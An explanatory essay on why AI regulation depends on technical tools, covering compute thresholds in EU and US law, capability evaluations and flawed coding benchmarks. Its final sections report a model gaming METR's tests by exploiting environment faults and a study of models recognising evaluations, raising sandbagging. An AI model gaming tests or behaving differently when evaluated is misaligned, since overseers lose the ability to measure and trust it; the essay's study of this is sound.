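# Why AI Regulation Depends on Technical Options Existing First

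## What does it mean to say that AI regulation needs technical options first?

AI regulation is the set of binding rules that governments impose on companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence. Most of it is recent. China issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on synthetic media in 2022. The European Union adopted its AI Act, which covers many sectors, in 2024. California followed with SB 53, a law on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

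Many of these rules require things that engineers can do only in part, such as showing that a model is safe. Several researchers and at least one AI company have concluded from this that the techniques have to come first, because a law against a danger can achieve little until someone can measure or reduce that danger. One version of this idea is nearly obvious, but others are false or depend on premises that their defenders seldom state. Examining the parts of a single rule helps to tell these versions apart.

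### The parts of a rule

Here is an invented rule on a frontier model:

> Before a company releases a general-purpose AI model that it trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, it must find out whether the model would seriously help a person with no scientific training make a biological weapon. If so, the company must add safeguards that reduce this help to a negligible level. An independent auditor must confirm both steps. A company that releases the model without that confirmation pays a fine of up to 5% of its yearly revenue.

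A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total used to train a model is its training compute. The opening condition, more than 10²⁶ FLOP, is the trigger that decides whether the duty applies to a given model or company. This kind of trigger, called a compute threshold, is a proxy for danger, which lawmakers care about but find harder to measure than arithmetic. Someone must still decide whether the total includes abandoned training runs, or the compute used to make artificial training data with another model. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) describes how engineers might work out several ways of counting, after which policymakers who want to cover only a handful of models would choose the one that does so and send it back for refinement. The regulator also needs a way to check the figure a company reports, or it has to trust the company.

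The duty depends on a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, in this case something dangerous. The test must turn "serious help" into a procedure with a result, and set a threshold above which help counts as serious. The duty also depends on a safeguard, a technical measure that reduces the chance or harm of misuse, such as a filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens. The filter must work even against people who try to get around it. If no safeguard cuts the help to a negligible level, the rule effectively bans every model that fails the test, whether or not the legislature wanted a ban.

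In an audit, someone independent of the developer checks compliance against stated criteria. The auditor needs access to the model, possibly including its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. The auditor also has to know that the model being tested is the one customers will get.

The sanction is the least technical part, since a fine requires little technology to impose or collect, though judges still have to understand the technical evidence. Other penalties do depend on technical methods. An order to withdraw a model achieves little once others have downloaded the weights, and an order to remove unlawfully used data from a trained model requires machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing the influence of chosen data without retraining the model from scratch.

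*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) groups the missing tools under six capacities. Assessment and operationalisation (turning a legal aim into a technical specification) support the duty in the invented rule. Access and verification support the audit. Security protects the weights throughout, and monitoring the wider industry helps a legislature decide where to set the trigger. The paper warns that solving every problem it lists would still not solve AI governance.

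### Three kinds of rule

A government worried about biological weapons could write AI companies' duty in different ways, and each would need different tools. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether the government steps in at the planning, acting or output stage of a company's work.

A prescriptive rule, also called technology-based, applies at the acting stage and specifies equipment or procedures, such as "Every model above the threshold must run filter X." Inspection is simple, because the inspector only has to check whether filter X is running. It is harder for the government to establish beforehand that filter X works for every company and for next year's models as well. A performance-based rule sets a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it, as the invented rule does with its "negligible level" of help. The government doesn't need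 to know how to build a safeguard, but it must be able to measure the result, and measure it well if 5% of a company's revenue depends on the measurement. A management-based rule requires the company to plan for its own risks by listing the ways its model could help an attacker, deciding what to do about each, and keeping records. A developer might present the outcome as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

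Coglianese and Lazer favour performance-based rules when a government can easily measure the outcome it cares about, and prescriptive rules when the regulated companies use similar technology that changes little from year to year. When neither condition holds, they see a strong case in theory for management-based rules. Frontier AI has few companies, but their methods change fast and nobody has a way to measure the risk of a catastrophe, so it falls into this last group.

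American meat inspectors, for example, used to look at carcasses and smell them, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required processors to identify each point in production where they could control a hazard, set a limit there, monitor it and keep records for inspectors to read. This approach still needs instruments, because a plant that sets a limit needs something to measure, such as temperature, and the department may take its own samples. But the tools can be cruder, and the company has most of them.

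Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that this approach has a weakness, because companies may write plans that suit their own interests or fail to carry out costly ones. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, for example, requires firms to write reduction plans but not to carry them out.

### Four claims

People who say that technology must come first may mean any of these:

1. No rule on AI works without technical tools.
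2. Governments cannot enforce some kinds of rule without technical tools.
3. Governments should therefore wait.
4. Researchers should therefore build the tools.

Few people seriously defend the claim that every AI rule needs a technical tool to exist first. The closest is *Scaling AI Regulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone with a background in law and AI governance who believes that "the only way regulation can work is if it follows safety research". But the post also faults the EU for missing a chance to speed up safety research by law, which is hard to reconcile with the view that law must follow that research. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today*, a proposal to fund the American standards agency NIST, calls measurement "a prerequisite to effective regulation". Clark (2026), who built measurement teams at Anthropic, is more careful in *Import AI 446* and calls it a prerequisite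 for "most forms" of AI governance. Nobody should claim more than "most", because a duty to register with a regulator or publish a safety plan needs only a filing system. If filing systems counted as technical tools, the claim would cover these rules too, but nobody could use it to decide what to build.

The claim that some rules need technical options first is much harder to deny. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022) gives the example of distant data centres, where its author knows of no politically acceptable way to find out whether a company is training an unsafe system. Political acceptability matters because governments are unlikely to adopt an enforcement method that exposes commercial and military secrets or is very expensive, even if it catches every violator. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, and the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on a broad range of equipment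 to deal with it.

A lack of technical options justifies delaying regulation only if a premature rule does more harm than a late one. *Radical Optionality* comes closest to recommending delay, advising governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while they build up their capacity to regulate. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, draws the opposite conclusion. It grants that "the tests don't exist yet" and for that reason defends the Obernolte-Trahan bill in Congress, which would license private verifiers to monitor the most powerful models continuously while the science develops. California passed a law on similar organisations in early September 2026, according to Albergotti (2026) in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, though he expects such laws to go out of date almost at once.

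The claim that researchers should build the tools is the most popular of the four and needs the least support. It requires only that some worthwhile rule depends on a tool that doesn't exist yet, and someone who holds it can also want legislation immediately. Its best-known recent statement is Steinhardt's *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* (2026). MATS's profile *Jacob Steinhardt* lists him as founder and chief executive of Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that makes such tools, so he has a stake in the answer. That is a reason to examine his examples closely, but not to dismiss them.

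### Where the law and the technique part company

*Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compares passages from official texts with the technical state of the art to see how many real rules depend on tools that do not exist yet. The EU text is the AI Act. The US texts are the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of principles, and the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Chinese texts are the provisions on recommendation algorithms and those on synthetic media.

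The AI Act calls for attention to bias in the data behind high-risk AI systems, which are those used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring, or in a regulated product. But Reuel and colleagues found no generally accepted way to define fairness in technical terms. The American and Chinese texts both require protection of personal information, but researchers have got language models to reveal such information with hostile prompts, and no robust defence existed.

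The AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies can comply, but regulators had no way to tell whether someone was secretly training a large model. Chips that limit or report their own computations were only a proposal.

Both the EU and the United States demanded evaluations of models, but for a wide range of risks no evaluation existed, and researchers disagreed about how far to trust those that did. For outputs, the Chinese provisions require recommendation services to promote mainstream values and stop "negative information", but training a model towards chosen values works imperfectly and users can get round that training. The American order promoted watermarks, which are signals in generated content that software can later recognise. Methods for adding them had improved, but AI-generated text, images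 and sound without a watermark remained difficult to detect.

Engineers might be able to build the instrument needed to close the gap in compute, but closing the gap in fairness also requires someone with authority to decide which inequalities a hiring system may produce, which technical research can't settle. Reuel and colleagues recognize this and reject the idea that technical fixes are enough on their own. They also point to a lack of people with the right expertise. Engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully understand the software behind the Boeing 737 crashes and classed it as low-risk, so it escaped closer scrutiny. A better test would have been of limited use because the agency did not know where to apply it.

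The survey is suggestive evidence. It covers passages chosen to illustrate a gap and does not count the requirements that companies can already meet, so it does not show what share of AI law depends on missing tools. The sentence on bias also comes from a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Still, the texts were real, and the EU later had to postpone its rules for high-risk systems while the technical standards were unfinished. IAPP's *A View from DC* (2026) quotes that year's AI Index, Stanford's annual report on the field, as saying that the frameworks for governing and evaluating AI "are falling behind".

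### Methane, milk and test rigs

Steinhardt supports his case for building the tools with historical examples. Oil and gas operators leaked huge amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space. Satellites can now attribute a leak to a particular operator, major leaks are repaired within days of detection, and the EU requires satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. The chassis dynamometer, a rig that simulates the resistance of the road, gave American regulators repeatable measurements of fuel efficiency and so made fuel-economy standards possible. In his account, falling costs can also make standards possible. Cheap pasteurisation made safe milk the normal product, and mandatory standards have since cut outbreaks of typhoid.

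Steinhardt argues that AI lacks equivalent technical options. The AI Act requires evaluations with standardised, state-of-the-art tools, but without test suites that others can repeat, each developer largely decides how to measure its own system. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, often spends person-months on one suite. Companies keep auditors away from weights and logs to protect trade secrets. Steinhardt therefore wants shared tests, cheaper tests, and techniques such as secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments where an auditor could analyse a model without being able to copy it. Clark agrees with Steinhardt's general thesis.

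The analogies with methane and fuel are limited because people already knew that those quantities mattered. Climate scientists understood what methane does before anyone photographed a leak, and the camera showed them where the leaks were. For AI, it is often unclear what to measure. Steinhardt concedes that the right target is "less obvious" than carbon dioxide was for the climate, and suggests METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete. This is a useful gauge of progress, but a statute could not simply use it in place of a measure of harm. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), also called readings above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. Bucknall cites a transparency index in which developers averaged 89% for reporting what their systems can do and 15% for reporting their impacts,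 and he suspects this is partly because developers have no good way to assess impacts.

A second problem with the test rig is that companies can cheat it, as Volkswagen did. Some of its diesel engines could not meet the American limits without losing performance, as Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions* explains, so the company fitted software that recognised the laboratory test and changed how the engine ran during it. The law expressly forbade such devices. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* notes that makers of heavy-duty diesel engines had already paid $83 million in 1998 after a similar scandal. In these cases the regulator knew exactly which gas it wanted to limit and had a good instrument for measuring it, but companies still found ways to pass the test while emitting more on the road.

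Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, think that AI makes this worse, because a model may recognise an evaluation and adapt to it without any engineer telling it to. They go too far when they write that models learn from a test while taking it. An ordinary benchmark run does not change the weights. The adaptation happens when a developer trains the next version, sometimes by accident, as when OpenAI found that test questions had slipped into GPT-4's training data. Their practical advice still holds: use several measures instead of one score, and put an expiry date on every evaluation framework. This is advice about maintaining measurement tools, so it presupposes that some already exist.

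Food safety provides evidence on both sides. Steinhardt cites the genetic sequencing of bacteria, which let investigators trace an outbreak to its source. But Coglianese and Lazer use the same industry as an example of government imposing duties on processors even though it could not readily detect the microbes. They also note that a regulator can sometimes avoid measuring an outcome if some input tracks it closely. For example, carbon dioxide emissions can be calculated from the fuel burned, without a detector on every exhaust pipe. Lawmakers have tried to use training compute in much the same way, but there is no fixed relationship between compute and a model's danger like the chemical one between petrol and carbon dioxide.

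## What can a law measure to decide which AI models it covers?

Training compute has no fixed relationship to danger, so legislators who use it have had to rely on a statistical regularity. When developers use more compute to train larger models on more text, the models make fewer errors in predicting text they have not seen. The errors fall along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from a George Washington University law journal, reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when scores jumped. A legislature can therefore use a compute figure to infer roughly how capable a model will be in general, but not whether it can do a particular dangerous thing.

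### Counting operations

Legislators accepted this loose connection because compute is convenient. Developers plan training runs and reserve chips well in advance, so they know roughly how much compute a model will take before training starts. A law can therefore impose duties, such as protecting the weights from theft, from the first day of training. The unit is the same for every chip and every company. Cloud providers already bill by the hour of chip use, and an inspector with access to the invoices could check a developer's figure against them. Large amounts of compute are also expensive (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million), so a high threshold excludes universities and small firms without the law having to exempt them.

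Anyone can do the basic sum on paper. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation for large language models of the dense type, in which every parameter helps to process every piece of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are another name for a model's weights, and tokens are the words and fragments of words it learns from. Each parameter costs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model reads a token. Working out how to adjust that parameter costs about four more, which makes six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

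6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ and below the threshold of 10²⁶ that American states use. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published for anyone to download, is about this size.

A developer can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. In the Commission's example, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a top speed of 300 trillion operations per second. At an assumed 50% utilisation, the total is about 10²³ FLOP. Two methods help an inspector because a developer who wants to understate the total has to make both results low.

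Neither method is exact. The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer honestly believes to be within 30%. A company that used 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith and stay under the European threshold. This matters little while most models are far from the threshold, but it would matter more if companies started designing models to finish just below it.

### The triggers in current law

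The EU AI Act defines its top tier of models by capability, not compute. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission is supposed to judge this with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", which the Act leaves it to specify later in secondary legislation. In the meantime, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The legislature wanted to measure capability but had no agreed way to do it, so it used a compute threshold as a substitute. An agreed method does not seem close. According to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission gave work on the criteria for systemic risk low priority for the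 year.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the line, which may be before training starts. The developer can argue that its model is, exceptionally, not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof and cannot rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

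A second figure, 10²³ FLOP, helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The model must also generate language, or turn text into images or video. The draft guidelines set this threshold at 10²², as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes, but the Commission raised it after concluding that the models between the two figures came from academic and non-profit research groups. Even the higher threshold is only indicative. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules.

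In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all cover models starting at 10²⁶ training operations. All three reserve their heavier duties for "large frontier developers", companies that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls the three sets of definitions "materially identical". In Illinois, the operation count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that New York also requires more than $100 million in compute costs. That requirement may be left over from an earlier version of the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that New York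 has since overhauled the act.

The European threshold appears to be unchanged. The EU made its first substantive amendment to the AI Act in July 2026, but the changes listed in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) include none to the threshold, and the rules on general-purpose models kept their timetable. The Commission had made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026. In April, however, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. For now, the 400-billion-parameter model above is in Europe's most heavily regulated class of models but is not covered by any of the three American laws.

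### How the number goes stale

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. The law-journal article cites estimates that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ two years later. If efficiency tripled each year, it would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴, so the choice of rate makes little difference. A model as capable as those the EU meant to cover would need less than 10²³ FLOP, the threshold for counting as general-purpose at all, after about five years at the slower rate and a little over four at the faster.

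These rates describe the main phase of training, and estimates vary much more once later improvements are included. The same article puts the gain from techniques applied after that phase, such as fine-tuning and teaching a model to use tools, at the equivalent of 5 to 30 times more training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite a far higher figure from Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who compared letting a model reason before it answers to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. Brown was lecturing about his own company's product, and his figure can hardly apply to tasks where extra reasoning doesn't help. One proposal is to write thresholds in "effective compute", which would adjust FLOP for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. Someone would have to publish an index for that adjustment, and with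 estimates this far apart, there is no accepted way to calculate one.

The reasoning models that Brown described also pose a more basic problem for training thresholds, which don't count the compute a model uses when it runs. OpenAI released one of these models, o1, in September 2024, the month in which California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The model does better on many tasks when it has more time, and so more compute, to work on a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Compute used at run time would be hard to add to a threshold because it depends on the customer as well as the model. The same weights are more capable for someone who pays for an hour of thinking than for someone who pays for a minute. A company can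 also run dozens of small models together on one task, and the combined system may do things that none of them could do alone.

Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, creates another gap. Suppose a second company has the 400-billion-parameter model write 5 trillion tokens of text, then trains its own 30-billion-parameter model on them. The European Commission's guidelines require the company to count the compute used to generate the text, unless the text is public. At two operations per parameter per token, that is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the small model adds 9 × 10²³. The total, 4.9 × 10²⁴, is less than half the European threshold because the guidelines leave out the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the larger model. If the text were already public, the company would count only the 9 × 10²³.

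A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the Commission's indicative test is whether the change took more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could therefore use more compute to alter that model than the amount that makes a new model a systemic risk, without meeting the test.

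The Commission left some things out because a developer often can't know what went into a model it didn't train, and because public text written by a machine may be impossible to tell from other public text. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other choices that a precise definition must settle, such as whether to count the compute used in a failed experiment or by a model that keeps learning after release. The Commission doesn't count a failed experiment if it taught only the researchers something, but American states could decide differently, and a model might then be covered in one state but not in another.

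As companies keep spending more on training, models far from the frontier exceed the threshold, even though some capable models still fall below it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above 10²⁶ FLOP today but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the lower European threshold within months.

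These two errors call for opposite corrections. A legislature worried about a fixed danger, such as useful help with a biological weapon, should lower its threshold as training becomes more efficient. One that wants to cover only the most advanced models, whatever they can do, should raise it as leading developers spend more. The Commission reads "high-impact capabilities" as a standard that moves with the frontier. Yet under the AI Act, the figure should also reflect improvements in algorithms, which alone would lower it. Better data on efficiency won't settle the new number until someone decides whether 10²⁵ is meant to track a fixed danger or the frontier.

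### Other things a law could count

A legislature could drop compute and use a different trigger, but every candidate needs somebody to measure something.

| Trigger | What someone must measure | When the figure exists |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Roughly, before training |
| Capability | Performance on tests of dangerous abilities | After training, at least in part |
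| Company size or spending | Revenue, or money spent on AI research | Every financial year |
| Number of users | People or businesses that rely on the model | After release |
| Use | What each customer does with the model | When the customer does it |

Legislators care most about capability, but the tests for it are immature, and a developer can't know the results when it plans a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. A legislature could address this by requiring every developer to run the tests. It would then need some other criterion to decide who counts as a developer, or the requirement would cover even student projects.

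Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. Their sample rule covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Accountants already audit spending, and the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their methods. The rule would also address risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as a spy on the staff or the theft of an algorithm. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law have long had ways to treat related firms as one.

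The proposal still needs technical definitions. The sample text counts only research aimed at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", so an accountant would have to decide which chips and salaries served that aim. Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that a spending test would miss smaller companies if the ability to help with biological weapons spread to them.

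The three states use revenue, which is easier to audit than research spending but less closely related to the danger a model poses. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has nothing on sale yet has almost no revenue, so it would avoid the heavier duties however capable its model was. The rule on affiliates does, however, cover a small laboratory that belongs to a large group.

The number of users is a rough measure of how far a fault would spread. If a flaw let attackers misdirect a system that hundreds of millions of people rely on, the harm could be great even if the model could not cause a catastrophe by itself. But a model that a company uses only internally has no outside users to count, and once people can download a model's weights, nobody knows how many users it has.

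A trigger based on use suits harms that arise in a particular setting, such as unfair hiring, but it comes too late for dangers that begin in training. It can also cover a very wide range of uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill on AI systems that influence decisions about jobs, loans and other services. They argue that it might have required a business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. This is the broadest reading of the bill, and they acknowledge that a court might have rejected it. Even so, someone would have had to decide which of an enormous number of ordinary uses counted.

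### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of these faults. The law-journal article describes a threshold as a filter for selecting models that deserve further scrutiny, and recommends capability tests for the models it catches. On this view, a threshold has to be easy to apply and catch most of the models worth examining without burdening the rest too much, but it doesn't have to measure danger. A crude threshold would be hard to defend if crossing it meant a ban, but if it means notifying a regulator and testing the model, a developer caught by mistake loses only some time and money. The European procedure mostly fits this description, since a developer can contest the presumption, though the developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

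This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too many models, but a weaker one to the complaint that they miss some, because nobody tests the models below the threshold. Some of those models could be dangerous. Researchers repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to look for poisons, and in under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. Specialised models like this can take very little compute to train. President Biden's executive order tried to cover some of them with a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but a regulator would then have to verify what was in the training data as well as how much compute the developer used.

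A legislature could add a safety margin by lowering its compute threshold. If later improvements can be worth 5 to 30 times the original training compute, a legislature worried about what models can do at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to set the threshold between 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European threshold falls within that range, which makes it look less overcautious, but a threshold that low would also cover many more models and require many more people to examine them.

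Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a less costly hybrid, in which the law would cover everything a company does once it has trained a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP. That would include the company's small reasoning models and distilled models. The hybrid would still miss a different company that trained a small model on the large one's outputs. In the EU, the Commission can designate such a model even if it falls below the EU's compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But someone must first find out what the small model can do.

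## Are tests of dangerous capabilities good enough to carry legal duties?

Developers already run capability evaluations before they release a model, and mostly use the results for their own decisions. A law that attaches a duty or a fine to a result needs a more dependable test, like the breath test in British drink-driving law. The machine at the police station measures the alcohol that makes a driver dangerous. The police take two breath samples and count only the lower reading. A driver can't easily fool the machine, and engineers know how far off its readings are likely to be.

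A legal test of an AI model has to measure the danger named in the law and give about the same answer when someone else repeats it. Neither the company nor the model should be able to game it. It also needs a known margin of error, because otherwise a court can't tell a model just over the legal threshold from one just under it.

### What European law asks for

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. It is hard for a protocol to be both standardised and state of the art, because it becomes standard after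 many laboratories have used it, and by then it may no longer suit the newest models.

Article 55 does not specify a testing protocol. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds some detail for companies that choose to sign it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models.

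The code asks signatories to draw out as much of a model's ability as they can, a process called elicitation, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. A tester might give the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), these methods must guard against deception by the model and match what likely misusers could do themselves.

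Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exceptions. A company is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if it shows, partly through comparable benchmark scores, that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. A bad benchmark could therefore exempt a model from independent evaluation as well as mislead its developer.

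artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that signatories write their own safety frameworks, which set out when they will evaluate a model and how they will reduce the risks. In practice, this is largely a management-based rule, and the regulator depends on the company's choice of test. Advice on how to choose tests was still tentative when the duty began. The research organisation RAND had published its *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) only three months earlier.

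### One model, several scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR caught Sol exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

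| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks.

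If a statute imposed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's standard method but covered if METR treated cheating in either of the other two ways. Even under the standard method, a court would be unsure whether Sol was exempt, because 24 hours is well inside the estimate's confidence interval. No way of treating cheating is obviously correct. Breaking the rules doesn't show that a model can do the task properly, but an agent outside a test might also achieve its goal by breaking rules. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats.

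METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It still judged that Sol was below OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, based on other scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. This expert judgement may well be right, but a company or critic could contest it far more easily than a breath test.

Scores can also vary when nobody cheats. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, measures general problem-solving, not danger. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for it on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to decide which notes to keep. The Provider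 Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

The effort setting also affected scores on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the other harness, it never scored below 96.7%, even with reasoning set to "none".

ARC Prize keeps both harnesses because the Standard one allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other gives a better idea of what a model can do with good tools. A law about danger should give more weight to results with good tools, since a capable attacker would use them. The European code's requirement for strong elicitation is consistent with this. But nobody can show that a still better harness doesn't exist, so even a careful test gives only a lower limit on what a model can do.

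Scores from different harnesses are also easy to compare by mistake. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), how much Sol gained from a different harness. A regulator comparing this year's model with last year's could make the same mistake.

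### Faults in the questions

Many widely used benchmarks test coding, and OpenAI has used such results to track progress under its safety framework. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a fault report from a real software project, asks it to repair the code, and checks the repair with hidden tests. Three experts reviewed each of its 500 problems before OpenAI published the set in 2024. But *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its model o3 did not reliably solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests rejected correct repairs because, for example, the code did not use a particular function name that the problem never mentioned.

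That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the set, so a model that hadn't seen the problems in training would struggle to score much above 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%. But OpenAI also found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes, which means those problems were in the training data. A score around 80% could therefore reflect excellent coding ability or recall of the training data.

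OpenAI told other developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice after another audit. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it reports that human-supervised AI agents judged 27.4% of the 731 tasks broken, while a separate group of software engineers judged 34.1% broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The auditors did not all count the same faults, but a court would still struggle to derive a margin of error from these figures.

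The faults also raise scores as well as lower them. Leading models passed 80.3% of the tasks when only about 70% were sound, so they must have passed some broken ones, partly because weak tests accept incomplete repairs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, and that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark for that reason.

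Tests for biological or cyber dangers may have different error rates. Their designers can keep the questions secret, which makes it less likely that a model was trained on the answers, but also lets fewer outsiders find mistakes in the tests.

### Models that recognise a test

A model could pass a well-made test by recognising it and behaving differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests (413 records) and which came from real use (333). They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors.

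The experiment asked models directly, so it doesn't show that they notice tests unprompted or act on what they notice. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on awareness, provided the models answered honestly. It is also uncertain how a model would act if it detected a test. It might behave unusually well, underperform on purpose to hide an ability, or even behave worse because it recognizes that nothing in the test is real.

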